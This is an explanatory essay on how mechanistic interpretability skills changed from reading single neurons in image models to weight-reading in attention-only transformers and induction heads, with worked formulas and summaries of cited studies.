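# Which interpretability skills survived each change of tools, from single neurons to attribution graphs

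## What interpretability know-how is, and what it means for it to survive

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure, not a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them gradually until the network does well on examples, so developers end up with a working system but no account of how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

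Since 2017, the field has changed its main tools every year or two. Each time, the skills people had built with the old tool might or might not have carried over to the new one. Whether they did matters to anyone who wants to resume an idle line of research, because papers and code can be stored on a server, but it is much less clear that skills survive without use.

### One sentence through a transformer

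Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind present-day language models. A competent model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced how pythia-1b, a small open language model, gets this right.

The model first splits the text into tokens, here one per word, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. The five vectors then pass through 16 layers. Each layer adds its output to each vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream. Because every layer also takes its input from this total, a part in layer 3 can directly affect a part in layer 14.

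Training sets a network's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input sentence. Activations are numbers the network computes from each sentence, so they change from one sentence to the next.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). The attention block in pythia-1b has eight heads, and a head copies information from one token to another. One group of its weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another group determines what it takes from them. The MLP block works on each token separately and holds 8,192 neurons. A neuron multiplies the residual stream by its input weights and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, its activation. The neuron's output weights, scaled by that number, then go back into the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner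 Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole block as a sum over neurons, leaving out constant terms:

MLP(x) = Σ nᵤwᵤ, where nᵤ = g(x · vᵤ)

Here x is the residual stream, vᵤ and wᵤ are the input and output weights of neuron u, g is the nonlinear function and nᵤ is the activation.

In the cabinet sentence, Yao and colleagues found ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 whose activations are high at "keys" and at other plural subjects. An attention head in layer 13 carries the plural signal to "cabinet", the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Eight neurons in the last two layers then push the prediction towards or away from the correct verb form. A final matrix turns the residual stream at that token into a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary.

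"The subject is plural" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The eighteen neurons and the one head form a circuit, a small set of connected parts that produce a behaviour. Neurons and heads are identifiable parts of the architecture, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

The last term is basis, the set of units into which an analyst splits a network's activity. The 8,192 neurons of an MLP block are one basis, but an analyst could describe the same activity along other axes. In a purely linear stretch of a network, no set of axes is special, because one could rotate all the activations, undo the rotation in the next set of weights and get the same output. A neuron's nonlinear function removes this freedom because it acts on each axis separately. Researchers call the resulting basis privileged,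 meaning that its individual axes are more likely to mean something on their own. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so an analyst has much more reason to ask what the 512th neuron responds to than what the 512th number in the residual stream means.

### The tools, in order

From 2017 researchers studied image models neuron by neuron, and this work continued in the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles that the Transformer Circuits Thread dates from March 2020 to April 2021. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues turned to language models and read the weights of small transformers with attention heads but no MLP blocks. The main tool of 2022 and 2023 was patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another run to see whether the output changes. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large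 learned dictionary, went from first experiments in 2022 to the leading method by 2024. Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what a layer computes, appeared in 2024. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt, and TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* compared the technique to a brain scan. Another method trains one model to describe another's activations in English, and in September 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* described it as close to the state of the art. By then Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had returned to neurons as the unit of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

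### Know-how, software and findings

The study of "The keys to the cabinet" shows how know-how differs from both the software a researcher runs and the result. The software was an attribution method called RelP, and the result was the circuit. RelP multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how far the output would shift if that activation changed, and ranks the neurons by the product. Anyone with the code can produce the ranking.

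Between the two, Yao and colleagues made what they call "several judgment calls". They built the circuit around one attention head because it carried most of the information. They added a few neurons by hand because another method had identified them. They cut 21 candidates to 18 by removing the neurons that mattered least, but kept strong neurons that work against agreement, since they wanted to describe the model rather than raise a score. They also left out the first layer's MLP. Replacing its activity with an average damaged the model's predictions in general, while doing the same to layer 5 changed almost nothing. Including the first layer would therefore have made it hard to separate effects on plurals from general damage to the model. They say a general procedure would take more work.

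Know-how is what a practitioner must be able to do or judge, besides having the software, to get a sound result from a tool. Much of it resembles what scholars of other sciences call tacit knowledge.

A skill can stay in use after a finding it produced is overturned. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes reopening a grid of images for what researchers had for years called a "cat and car" neuron. Cammarata had seen the grid hundreds of times, but this time spent a few seconds asking what one thing the images might share, and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape. Neither the images nor the software had changed. Checking whether the new label is right takes a different skill from coming up with it.

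### Five kinds of know-how

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. Skills need a finer division, because someone may be very good at describing a neuron from examples but very bad at reading its weights. Five kinds of skill cover the work, and the cabinet study used all of them.

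*Reading what a unit responds to* usually starts from top examples, the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. The practitioner looks for what they have in common and then, if careful, looks at inputs that don't activate the unit. The second step can strongly affect the interpretation. Someone who looked only at plural subjects might mistake the ten neurons in pythia-1b for noun detectors. Yao and colleagues call them plural detectors because singular subjects activate them no more than words that aren't nouns.

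*Reading weights* means inferring what part of a model does from its fixed weights, without running a sentence through it. For instance, multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's final matrix gives the words that the neuron directly promotes. The skill is largely knowing which matrix products are meaningful. In the cabinet study, the researchers found the extra candidates by comparing neurons' output weights, scaled by how much each neuron's activation differed between singular and plural, with the direction that carried grammatical number in the next layer.

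*Testing causes by intervention* means changing something inside the network and measuring what happens to the output. Suppose G is the average log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. On the test sentences, G was 3.48. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, G dropped to 0.76, so the circuit was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%, necessary. When they replaced the activations with those from a matching sentence of the opposite number, G fell to −2.29. Swapping the subject itself gives −3.48, so the circuit was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, sufficient. Choosing what to replace, what to put in its place and what to measure is harder than the arithmetic. For example, setting activations to zero is simpler than averaging them, but Arora and colleagues note that it may put the network into states outside its normal range.

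*Building and running the tool* covers the settings and approximations inside the software. Anyone using RelP has to decide whether a neuron's score should include effects that pass through later MLP blocks, and Yao and colleagues see no clearly unbiased answer. When they tried both versions, the rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the choice matters much more for a long list than for a short one.

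*Judging when a result can be trusted* is the hardest to write down. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, the Google DeepMind researcher says people often arrive at a number, think it is big, and never check what they would have got by shuffling the data or guessing at random. Nanda also wants researchers to recognise when an experiment makes no sense from the start, for instance because it treats a basis as special when it is not privileged. To check the cabinet circuit, researchers tried other sentence structures and 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, where the circuit mostly held up, and they reported that it failed when they appended an adverb.

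### Five fates

When the main tool changes, a skill can go one of five ways.

| Fate | What has happened | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in use | Practitioners still exercise the skill on current models | Reading top examples, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as widely used |
| Taken over by software | A program or an AI model does the step, and people run it and check it | Searching for the parts that matter, where gradient scores can replace patching each part in turn |
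| Lapsed | Practitioners have largely stopped, though nobody has shown that the skill gives wrong answers | Splitting up a language model's activity by principal component analysis, no longer a leading method by 2025 |
| Discredited | Someone has shown that the skill misleads even in careful hands | Trusting certain gradient-based maps of which inputs mattered, after tests showed that the maps did not depend on the model |
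| Revived | Practitioners have taken the skill up again after it lapsed or fell into discredit | Tracing circuits through single neurons, in 2026 |

Real cases fit the table less neatly, because whether a skill has lapsed or been discredited depends on why people stopped using it, and they may have several reasons. Principal component analysis became less popular largely because it cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, and many researchers had come to believe that networks represent more features than that. Missing some features is a less serious flaw than finding features that aren't there.

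Software usually takes over only part of a skill. A program ranked the neurons in pythia-1b, but Yao and colleagues still judged the candidates, treating the ranking as a source of hypotheses and testing them by intervention.

When a skill is revived, it matters who revived it. Cammarata had worked on image-model neurons in 2020, so a return to a familiar grid of pictures is weak evidence that a newcomer could have done the same from the published papers.

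### Two tests of survival

People who say that a skill has survived may mean that guides and courses still teach it, which is a fact about the community that one can check against a syllabus. They may also mean that later tools have confirmed the skill's results, so that a method with different assumptions gives the same answer to the same question about the network.

Reading top examples could easily pass the test of teaching but fail the test of confirmation. It is the simplest way to describe a unit, so a beginner can expect to learn it early. Yet Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which people read very different meanings into the same direction in the network's activity, depending on which dataset had supplied the examples. They also cite earlier work showing that top examples suggest plausible descriptions even for directions picked arbitrarily. A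 description that changes with the dataset cannot be complete. Single neurons may fare better than directions, but these results are reason enough not to treat the teaching of a skill as proof that it works. Later work can also confirm a skill that dropped out of teaching because a newer tool looked more promising.

Researchers often label sparse autoencoder features the same way they label neurons, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. If a neuron and a feature receive the same label, the agreement may come more from the shared labeling method than from the network. An intervention is a better check because it can fail even when the label looks convincing.

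### What the evidence can bear

Most of the evidence about these skills comes from papers, practitioners' guides and researchers' own accounts of their work. Nobody has measured the skills directly across the whole period, for example by giving the same network to one group trained on 2018 tools and another trained on 2024 tools, then scoring their answers.

Papers are a poor record of know-how because authors write up the route that worked. Several people told Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on attention-only transformers, that they could make no sense of the paper when they read it but understood it after listening to him talk through it for three hours. Also, when authors stop mentioning a skill, they may have given it up, or it may have become too routine to mention. Researchers' accounts fill some of these gaps, but they come mostly from people who stayed in the field and have a view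 to defend.

Recordings of people at work come closer to direct observation. By the time of his interview with The Inside View, Nanda had published seven hours of video of himself doing research, much of which he spent staring at a model's weights, and had another sixteen hours unreleased. These recordings cover only one researcher at one stage of the field.

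## 2017 to 2021: reading single neurons in image models

Much of the field's early know-how came from studying one network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the categories of the labelled image collection ImageNet. Olah put the network's size at about 10,000 neurons in his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. By then, the team at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of them quite well, with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers.

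InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image. Each neuron produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero. Researchers refer to neurons by layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in layer mixed3b.

### Making an image to excite a neuron

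Top examples make it hard to tell apart things that occur together in photographs. Dog snouts nearly always come with dog heads, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a neuron needs. Feature visualisation tries to get round this by building an image from scratch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise x and repeatedly changed every pixel in the direction that raised the neuron's activation a:

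x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here ∇ₓa(x) is the gradient, the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel, and η is the step size. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the image should show what makes the neuron fire.

On its own, the method produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person, and a lot of the skill lay in preventing this. Each image took 2,560 steps. Before each step, the researchers padded the image, shifted it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, so that only patterns robust to small movements could grow. They also took the steps in a transformed space that removes the usual correlations between neighbouring pixels and between colours. The researchers had to choose how strongly to constrain the image. Weak constraints leave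 noise, while a strong one, such as a second network trained to model what photographs look like, gives realistic pictures but may make it unclear which parts came from the neuron and which from the constraint. The team released its methods in a software library, Lucid, so other people could use them without having to rediscover the settings.

A single optimised image could be misleading. For neuron 143 in layer mixed4a, the first image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. Fur texture now seemed a better description. The dataset images that activated the neuron most strongly were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog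 fur. However, the penalty can introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes.

The 2017 article already warned that feature visualisation would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. It reported that random directions in a layer often looked interpretable too, though less often than neurons did. It also gave the "cat and car" neuron as a reason to doubt that neurons were the right units of analysis.

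### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Many researchers in 2020 doubted that neurons tracked anything a person could name. In response, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments in *Zoom In* about a family of neurons that seem to detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then examined the evidence from the neurons' behaviour in *Curve Detectors*. They chose curves because artificial curves are easy to draw and because the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. The layer mixed3b has ten of these neurons, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it.

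Optimised images for these neurons always showed curves, even with the penalty for resemblance. This makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely, but it doesn't show what makes the neurons fire weakly. The researchers therefore looked at the full range of activations for 3b:379. It fired in 11% of cases, and strong activations were exponentially rarer than weak ones. They then sampled random images from each activation level. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised image, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Before the ReLU, values around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

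Many of the top examples for 3b:379 were clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers looked at which earlier neurons had made it fire. An earlier neuron with activation hᵢ and weight wᵢ contributes exactly wᵢhᵢ to 3b:379's value before the ReLU. For each photograph, they generated an image to match these contributions, and the results suggested that 3b:379 was responding to the curves in the photographs.

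Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The activations differed clearly between these groups, but many images in which Cammarata had seen no curve still excited the neuron. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata saw afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The generated images showed subtle curves in many of these photographs, and the researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding them. They may be right, but the generated images are weaker evidence than they seem, because they also come from feature visualisation, applied to earlier neurons that mostly respond to lines and curves, so one would expect them to look somewhat curved anyway.

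Weak activations also distort simple counts because they vastly outnumber strong ones, making a neuron that detects curves look as if it mostly does something else. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation level by its probability, which approximates how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. The researchers attributed the remaining 45%, a large share, to labelling errors and noisy images.

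The next evidence came from tuning curves, a neuroscience tool that plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 over their failure to use any. They rotated photographs that excited one curve detector and recorded the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its own orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing the next began, a pattern that would not be expected from a clock detector.

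Rotated photographs still contain details other than the curve, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied orientation and curvature separately. Some simple drawings raised the activation 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They also tested angles, in case the neuron fired for any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated it most when they were closest to a curve of the preferred orientation, and each further rounding of the corner raised the peak activation. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also left two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill these gaps.

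### Reading the weights, then setting them by hand

InceptionV1 connects an early curve detector to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, small enough to display as a picture. When the two neurons respond to similar orientations, the strong positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at each point along it. When they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next, so someone who understands one needs little more work to understand the other nine.

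A picture of the weights between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what the neurons detect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, used optimised images as names for the neurons, much as someone decompiling a program has to name its variables. If an image gives readers the wrong idea of a neuron, they will misread its weights too.

InceptionV1 also passes information through narrow layers, whose neurons are often hard to interpret. The researchers skipped these layers by multiplying the weight matrices on either side and ignoring the nonlinear function in between. This usually simplified the picture, but it was misleading for neuron 345 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, whichever side the detail is on. Fine detail can excite the neuron by one route and inhibit it by another. These effects cancel in the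 multiplied weights, so the neuron appears unaffected by fine detail. A practitioner has to know enough about the neuron to suspect that the multiplied weights are wrong. The researchers also concentrated on the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones mattered.

The hardest test of this reading was to build the circuit without copying it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm involving about 50,000 weights, in which the first layers detect edges, later ones assemble the edges into lines and small curves, and mixed3b assembles those into full curves. Olah, and then Cammarata, made an artificial version, using a short Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. When they showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-set neurons responded much as the trained ones did. The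 hand-set neurons handled colour and texture less well.

A labelled photograph can only show that a neuron fires when a curve is present. The hand-set network shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, and it would have failed if the researchers had badly misread the trained network's weights. It doesn't rule out that the trained network also detects curves in another way. Editing the trained weights tests this more directly. Olah reported that, in a different circuit, removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

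Later tools have mostly confirmed the result but changed how researchers describe it. Gorton (2024) trained sparse dictionaries on the same network and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations of the known neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a dictionary that groups its directions into blocks, and a single block covered every orientation. It describes the ten neurons as coarse slices of one continuous structure and the dictionary features as finer slices. It also explains why some curve neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Both studies reused the drawn curves and circular tuning plots of 2020, which stayed in use after researchers stopped treating each neuron as a separate feature.

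### Whether optimised images help people

The curve study used optimised images as one of several kinds of evidence. Elsewhere, people often treated them as the best evidence available, because they were supposed to isolate causes. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much they help. Participants saw images that excited one InceptionV1 feature map most and images that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

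The ten people in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with nine optimised images of each kind, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for optimised images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one exciting image, they chose correctly 64% of the time with optimised images and 73% with photographs.

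One objection is that the test used photographs, which gives reference photographs an advantage. The researchers replied that people mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural inputs. That is fair, but it leaves open whether optimised images are better at showing causes, which the next study addressed. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excited a unit and made two versions of each. One had a square patch covered where this reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which version still excited the unit more, which they should have been able to do if they understood what drove the unit.

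The 323 crowd workers scored 68% with optimised images and 60% with no reference images. They scored 66 to 67% with photographs, whether the photographs were intact or blurred everywhere except the key patch. A mixture of photographs and optimised images, which is how practitioners usually look at a unit, did no better. The margins of error were three to five percentage points, so the study found no advantage for optimised images over photographs on the task their supporters had recommended them for.

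Borowski and colleagues also compared lay participants with people who knew feature visualisation, or at least convolutional networks, and found no significant difference. This suggests that matching pictures to pictures takes little training, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to revive the method. But the experiment didn't test whether novices could do the harder parts of the curve study, which were naming a feature, suspecting that clocks were standing in for curves, and designing drawings that would tell the two apart.

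### When a convincing picture is wrong

An optimised image can also completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding six-unit circuits to InceptionV1. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. A small classifier inside the circuit distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during optimisation, and the circuit passes on the feather unit's activation for photographs and the doughnut unit's for synthetic images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but visualising it produces a picture of a doughnut. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer a wrong picture in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

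Their second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. They gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay silent until activations exceed the natural range. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few people will face a network rigged like this, so the researchers also tested unmodified networks. A good optimised image of a cat should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured this layer by layer, using the similarity between photographs of one class as the upper limit. The networks processed the optimised images along largely different paths from the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful, but conclude that it does not explain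 how networks process natural images.

Looking at photographs as well would expose the doughnut trick at once, because the unit's top examples would all show feathers. Top examples have a different weakness. In a 2021 study of BERT, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of top examples can change with the dataset. Any one dataset covers only a small part of what people could write, so its strongest examples may share a theme that comes from the dataset rather than the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a description on several datasets, and their finding applies to combinations of neurons as well as to single ones.

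### Which habits could leave image models

In light of these experiments, the curve study is most convincing where its evidence does not come from optimised images. Feature visualisation supplied the first pictures, the images that explained why a photograph excited a neuron, and the names used to interpret the weights, so an error in it could affect three of the arguments. The rotated photographs, the drawn curves and the hand-set weights could each have contradicted feature visualisation. The habit worth keeping is to combine methods that would go wrong for different reasons, because a few arguments with separate weaknesses are better evidence than many that share one.

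Sampling at every level of activation was also worth keeping. It takes little effort, works the same way for sentences as for photographs, and guards against descriptions that fit only extreme activations. The curve researchers did less to guard against the quirks of a single dataset. Their photographs came from ImageNet, though their drawings did not. They had seen similar detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a model trained on pictures of places, but they called that evidence anecdotal.

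Tuning curves and drawings depended more specifically on images. Orientation can be changed one degree at a time, and sentences have few properties like that. Researchers can still change one property of a sentence and hold the rest fixed, as Yao and colleagues did when they compared singular and plural versions of the same sentence. The small pictures of weights also depended on images, because they relied on positions in a two-dimensional grid.

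Feature visualisation was the hardest skill to carry over to language models. Words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, so following the gradient does not lead to another valid sentence. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) instead uses a search that swaps tokens in a prompt and keeps the versions with the best trade-off between activating the chosen neuron and reading like natural text. The method also works for directions that combine many neurons, and researchers can use it to try inputs a little outside what any dataset contains. Requiring fluency helps keep the input readable, roughly as random shifts and rotations did for images, and the user again has to decide how much activation to give up for readability.

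## 2021 to 2022: reading the weights of attention-only transformers

When researchers at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, they could no longer use feature visualisation, and they faced other problems too. Attention heads had no counterpart in image models, and the residual stream had no special axes to examine one by one. MLP blocks did have neurons, but Elhage and colleagues struggled to form hypotheses about most of them. The exceptions were some neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

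They therefore left out the MLP blocks and studied transformers with only attention heads and at most two layers. The curve researchers had used optimised images to name units in the middle of the network. Attention-only models don't require this step, because one can multiply their weight matrices together until the product relates words to words, which need no interpretation.

### The residual stream as a sum

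Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Suppose t is the current token, W_E is the matrix that turns a token into a vector, and W_U is the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. If head h adds the vector o_h to the stream, then

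logits = W_U (W_E t + Σ_h o_h) = W_U W_E t + Σ_h W_U o_h

The logits are a sum with one term per head, so researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to any word's logit, a method called direct logit attribution. To find out why a model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", researchers compare each head's contributions to the two logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

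The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced earlier, applies W_U to the running total after each layer and shows how the model's best guess develops. Elhage and colleagues preferred to look at the separate additions, since the running total mixes them together. Both methods miss indirect effects. A head that mainly supplies information to later layers may contribute almost nothing to the logits directly. Real models also rescale the running total whenever a layer takes input from it. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if one holds that factor fixed.

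### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn the vector at each token into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at token i with the key at each token j up to and including i, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

A_ij = softmax_j (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

The head then averages the values using these weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, converts the result into an addition to the stream:

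h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The query, key, value and output matrices of an attention head act only in pairs. W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from them. A researcher can therefore study these two products and ignore the individual queries, keys and values. A researcher can also record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, which makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens. Work on attribution graphs reused this step in 2025.

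Substituting the head's formula into the sum for a one-layer model gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first route skips every head, so it can only capture which word tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the others goes through one head, where the matrix W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to each word affects every possible next word, and W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E shows how strongly each current word attends to each earlier one.

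Reading the two together yields three-word rules such as "keep … in mind", where the current word "in" attends back to "keep" and the head promotes "mind". The formula also predicts a mistake. What a head copies from "keep" can't depend on the current word, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The researchers often found such errors in the weights.

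For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these matrices has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. The researchers searched for the largest entries and used eigenvalues as a summary. A positive eigenvalue of W_U W_OV W_E means that attending to some mixture of words raises the logits of that same mixture, which is roughly copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The test isn't proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some words it should copy, but the results agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the entries.

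### Composition between heads

In a two-layer model, the input to second-layer heads comes from a residual stream that includes the first layer's output. That output can affect a second-layer head's query, key or value, and Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In V-composition, the two heads act like one "virtual" head with attention pattern A^h₂A^h₁ and copying matrix W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, so they allow attention patterns that a one-layer model can't produce.

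To measure K-composition, the researchers calculated

‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, and subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices. Their diagram for one two-layer model was very clean. A single first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads, and there was no other significant composition.

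The diagram was wrong because their software had reordered the matrices in the product to save computing time. That reordering is valid for eigenvalues but changes this norm. The corrected diagram kept the main connection and added others, including a second first-layer head that two of the later heads relied on. The bug would have been hard to notice from the picture because the faulty formula responded most strongly to the kind of composition the theory predicted. The error didn't undermine the theory, since its other evidence didn't use that calculation.

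### An induction head by hand

The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. For example, with a vocabulary of three words, the head should predict "fox" after the sequence "red fox sat red".

In a small example, each token has a vector of six numbers. The first three identify the token, so "red" is (1, 0, 0), "fox" is (0, 1, 0) and "sat" is (0, 0, 1). The last three start at zero. A first-layer head attends entirely to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the last three places. The vector at "fox" becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), meaning "fox, preceded by red". For simplicity, the head adds nothing to the first token's vector.

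The induction head's W_QK compares the first three numbers at the current token with the last three at each candidate token and multiplies the match by 4. Softmax converts a score of 4 into an attention weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) = 0.948.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the first layer | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | fox | red | 4 | 0.948 |
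| 3 | sat | fox | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | red | sat | 0 | 0.017 |

Suppose that W_OV and W_U together copy the attended token's identity into the logits, multiplied by 3. "Fox" then gets 3 × 0.948 = 2.84, "red" gets 3 × (0.017 + 0.017) = 0.10 and "sat" gets 0.05. If we ignore the direct route from "red" to the output, softmax gives "fox" a probability of 89%. Without the first-layer head, all four attention scores are zero, so each position gets an attention weight of 0.25. Because "red" occurs twice, it becomes the most likely token at 51%, and "fox" falls to 24%.

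In path-expanded form, the score that does the work is

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}

where "ind" and "prev" stand for the induction head and the previous-token head. It compares the current token with the one before the candidate, which is K-composition. Anyone who looked only at the induction head's attention weights would see "red" attending to "fox" and have no idea why.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Like the drawn curves in the image work, the repeated tokens isolated one property with an input the network would rarely meet. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matching matrix in the formula above and the copying matrix should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and every induction head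 in the model scored near the maximum on both.

### From one circuit to in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of this improvement in models of any size. They measured the improvement as the difference in loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) between the 50th and 500th tokens.

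Reading weights was much harder in models with MLP blocks, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" redefined an induction head by its behaviour. Given a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition made it possible to study 34 models throughout training, but it lost some detail about mechanism. In GPT-2, for example, the researchers had seen evidence of induction heads that use Q-composition to find the position of the earlier occurrence and move one place forward.

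In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the benefit of context rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4, where it stayed. One-layer models showed neither change. The timing suggests that induction heads caused the increase, but something else could have caused both changes. For instance, models might develop a general ability to combine heads across layers at this stage, and induction heads might be only one result. The large models also had only about 15 training snapshots, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

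To go beyond timing, they altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change lets a single layer do what normally requires two. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier.

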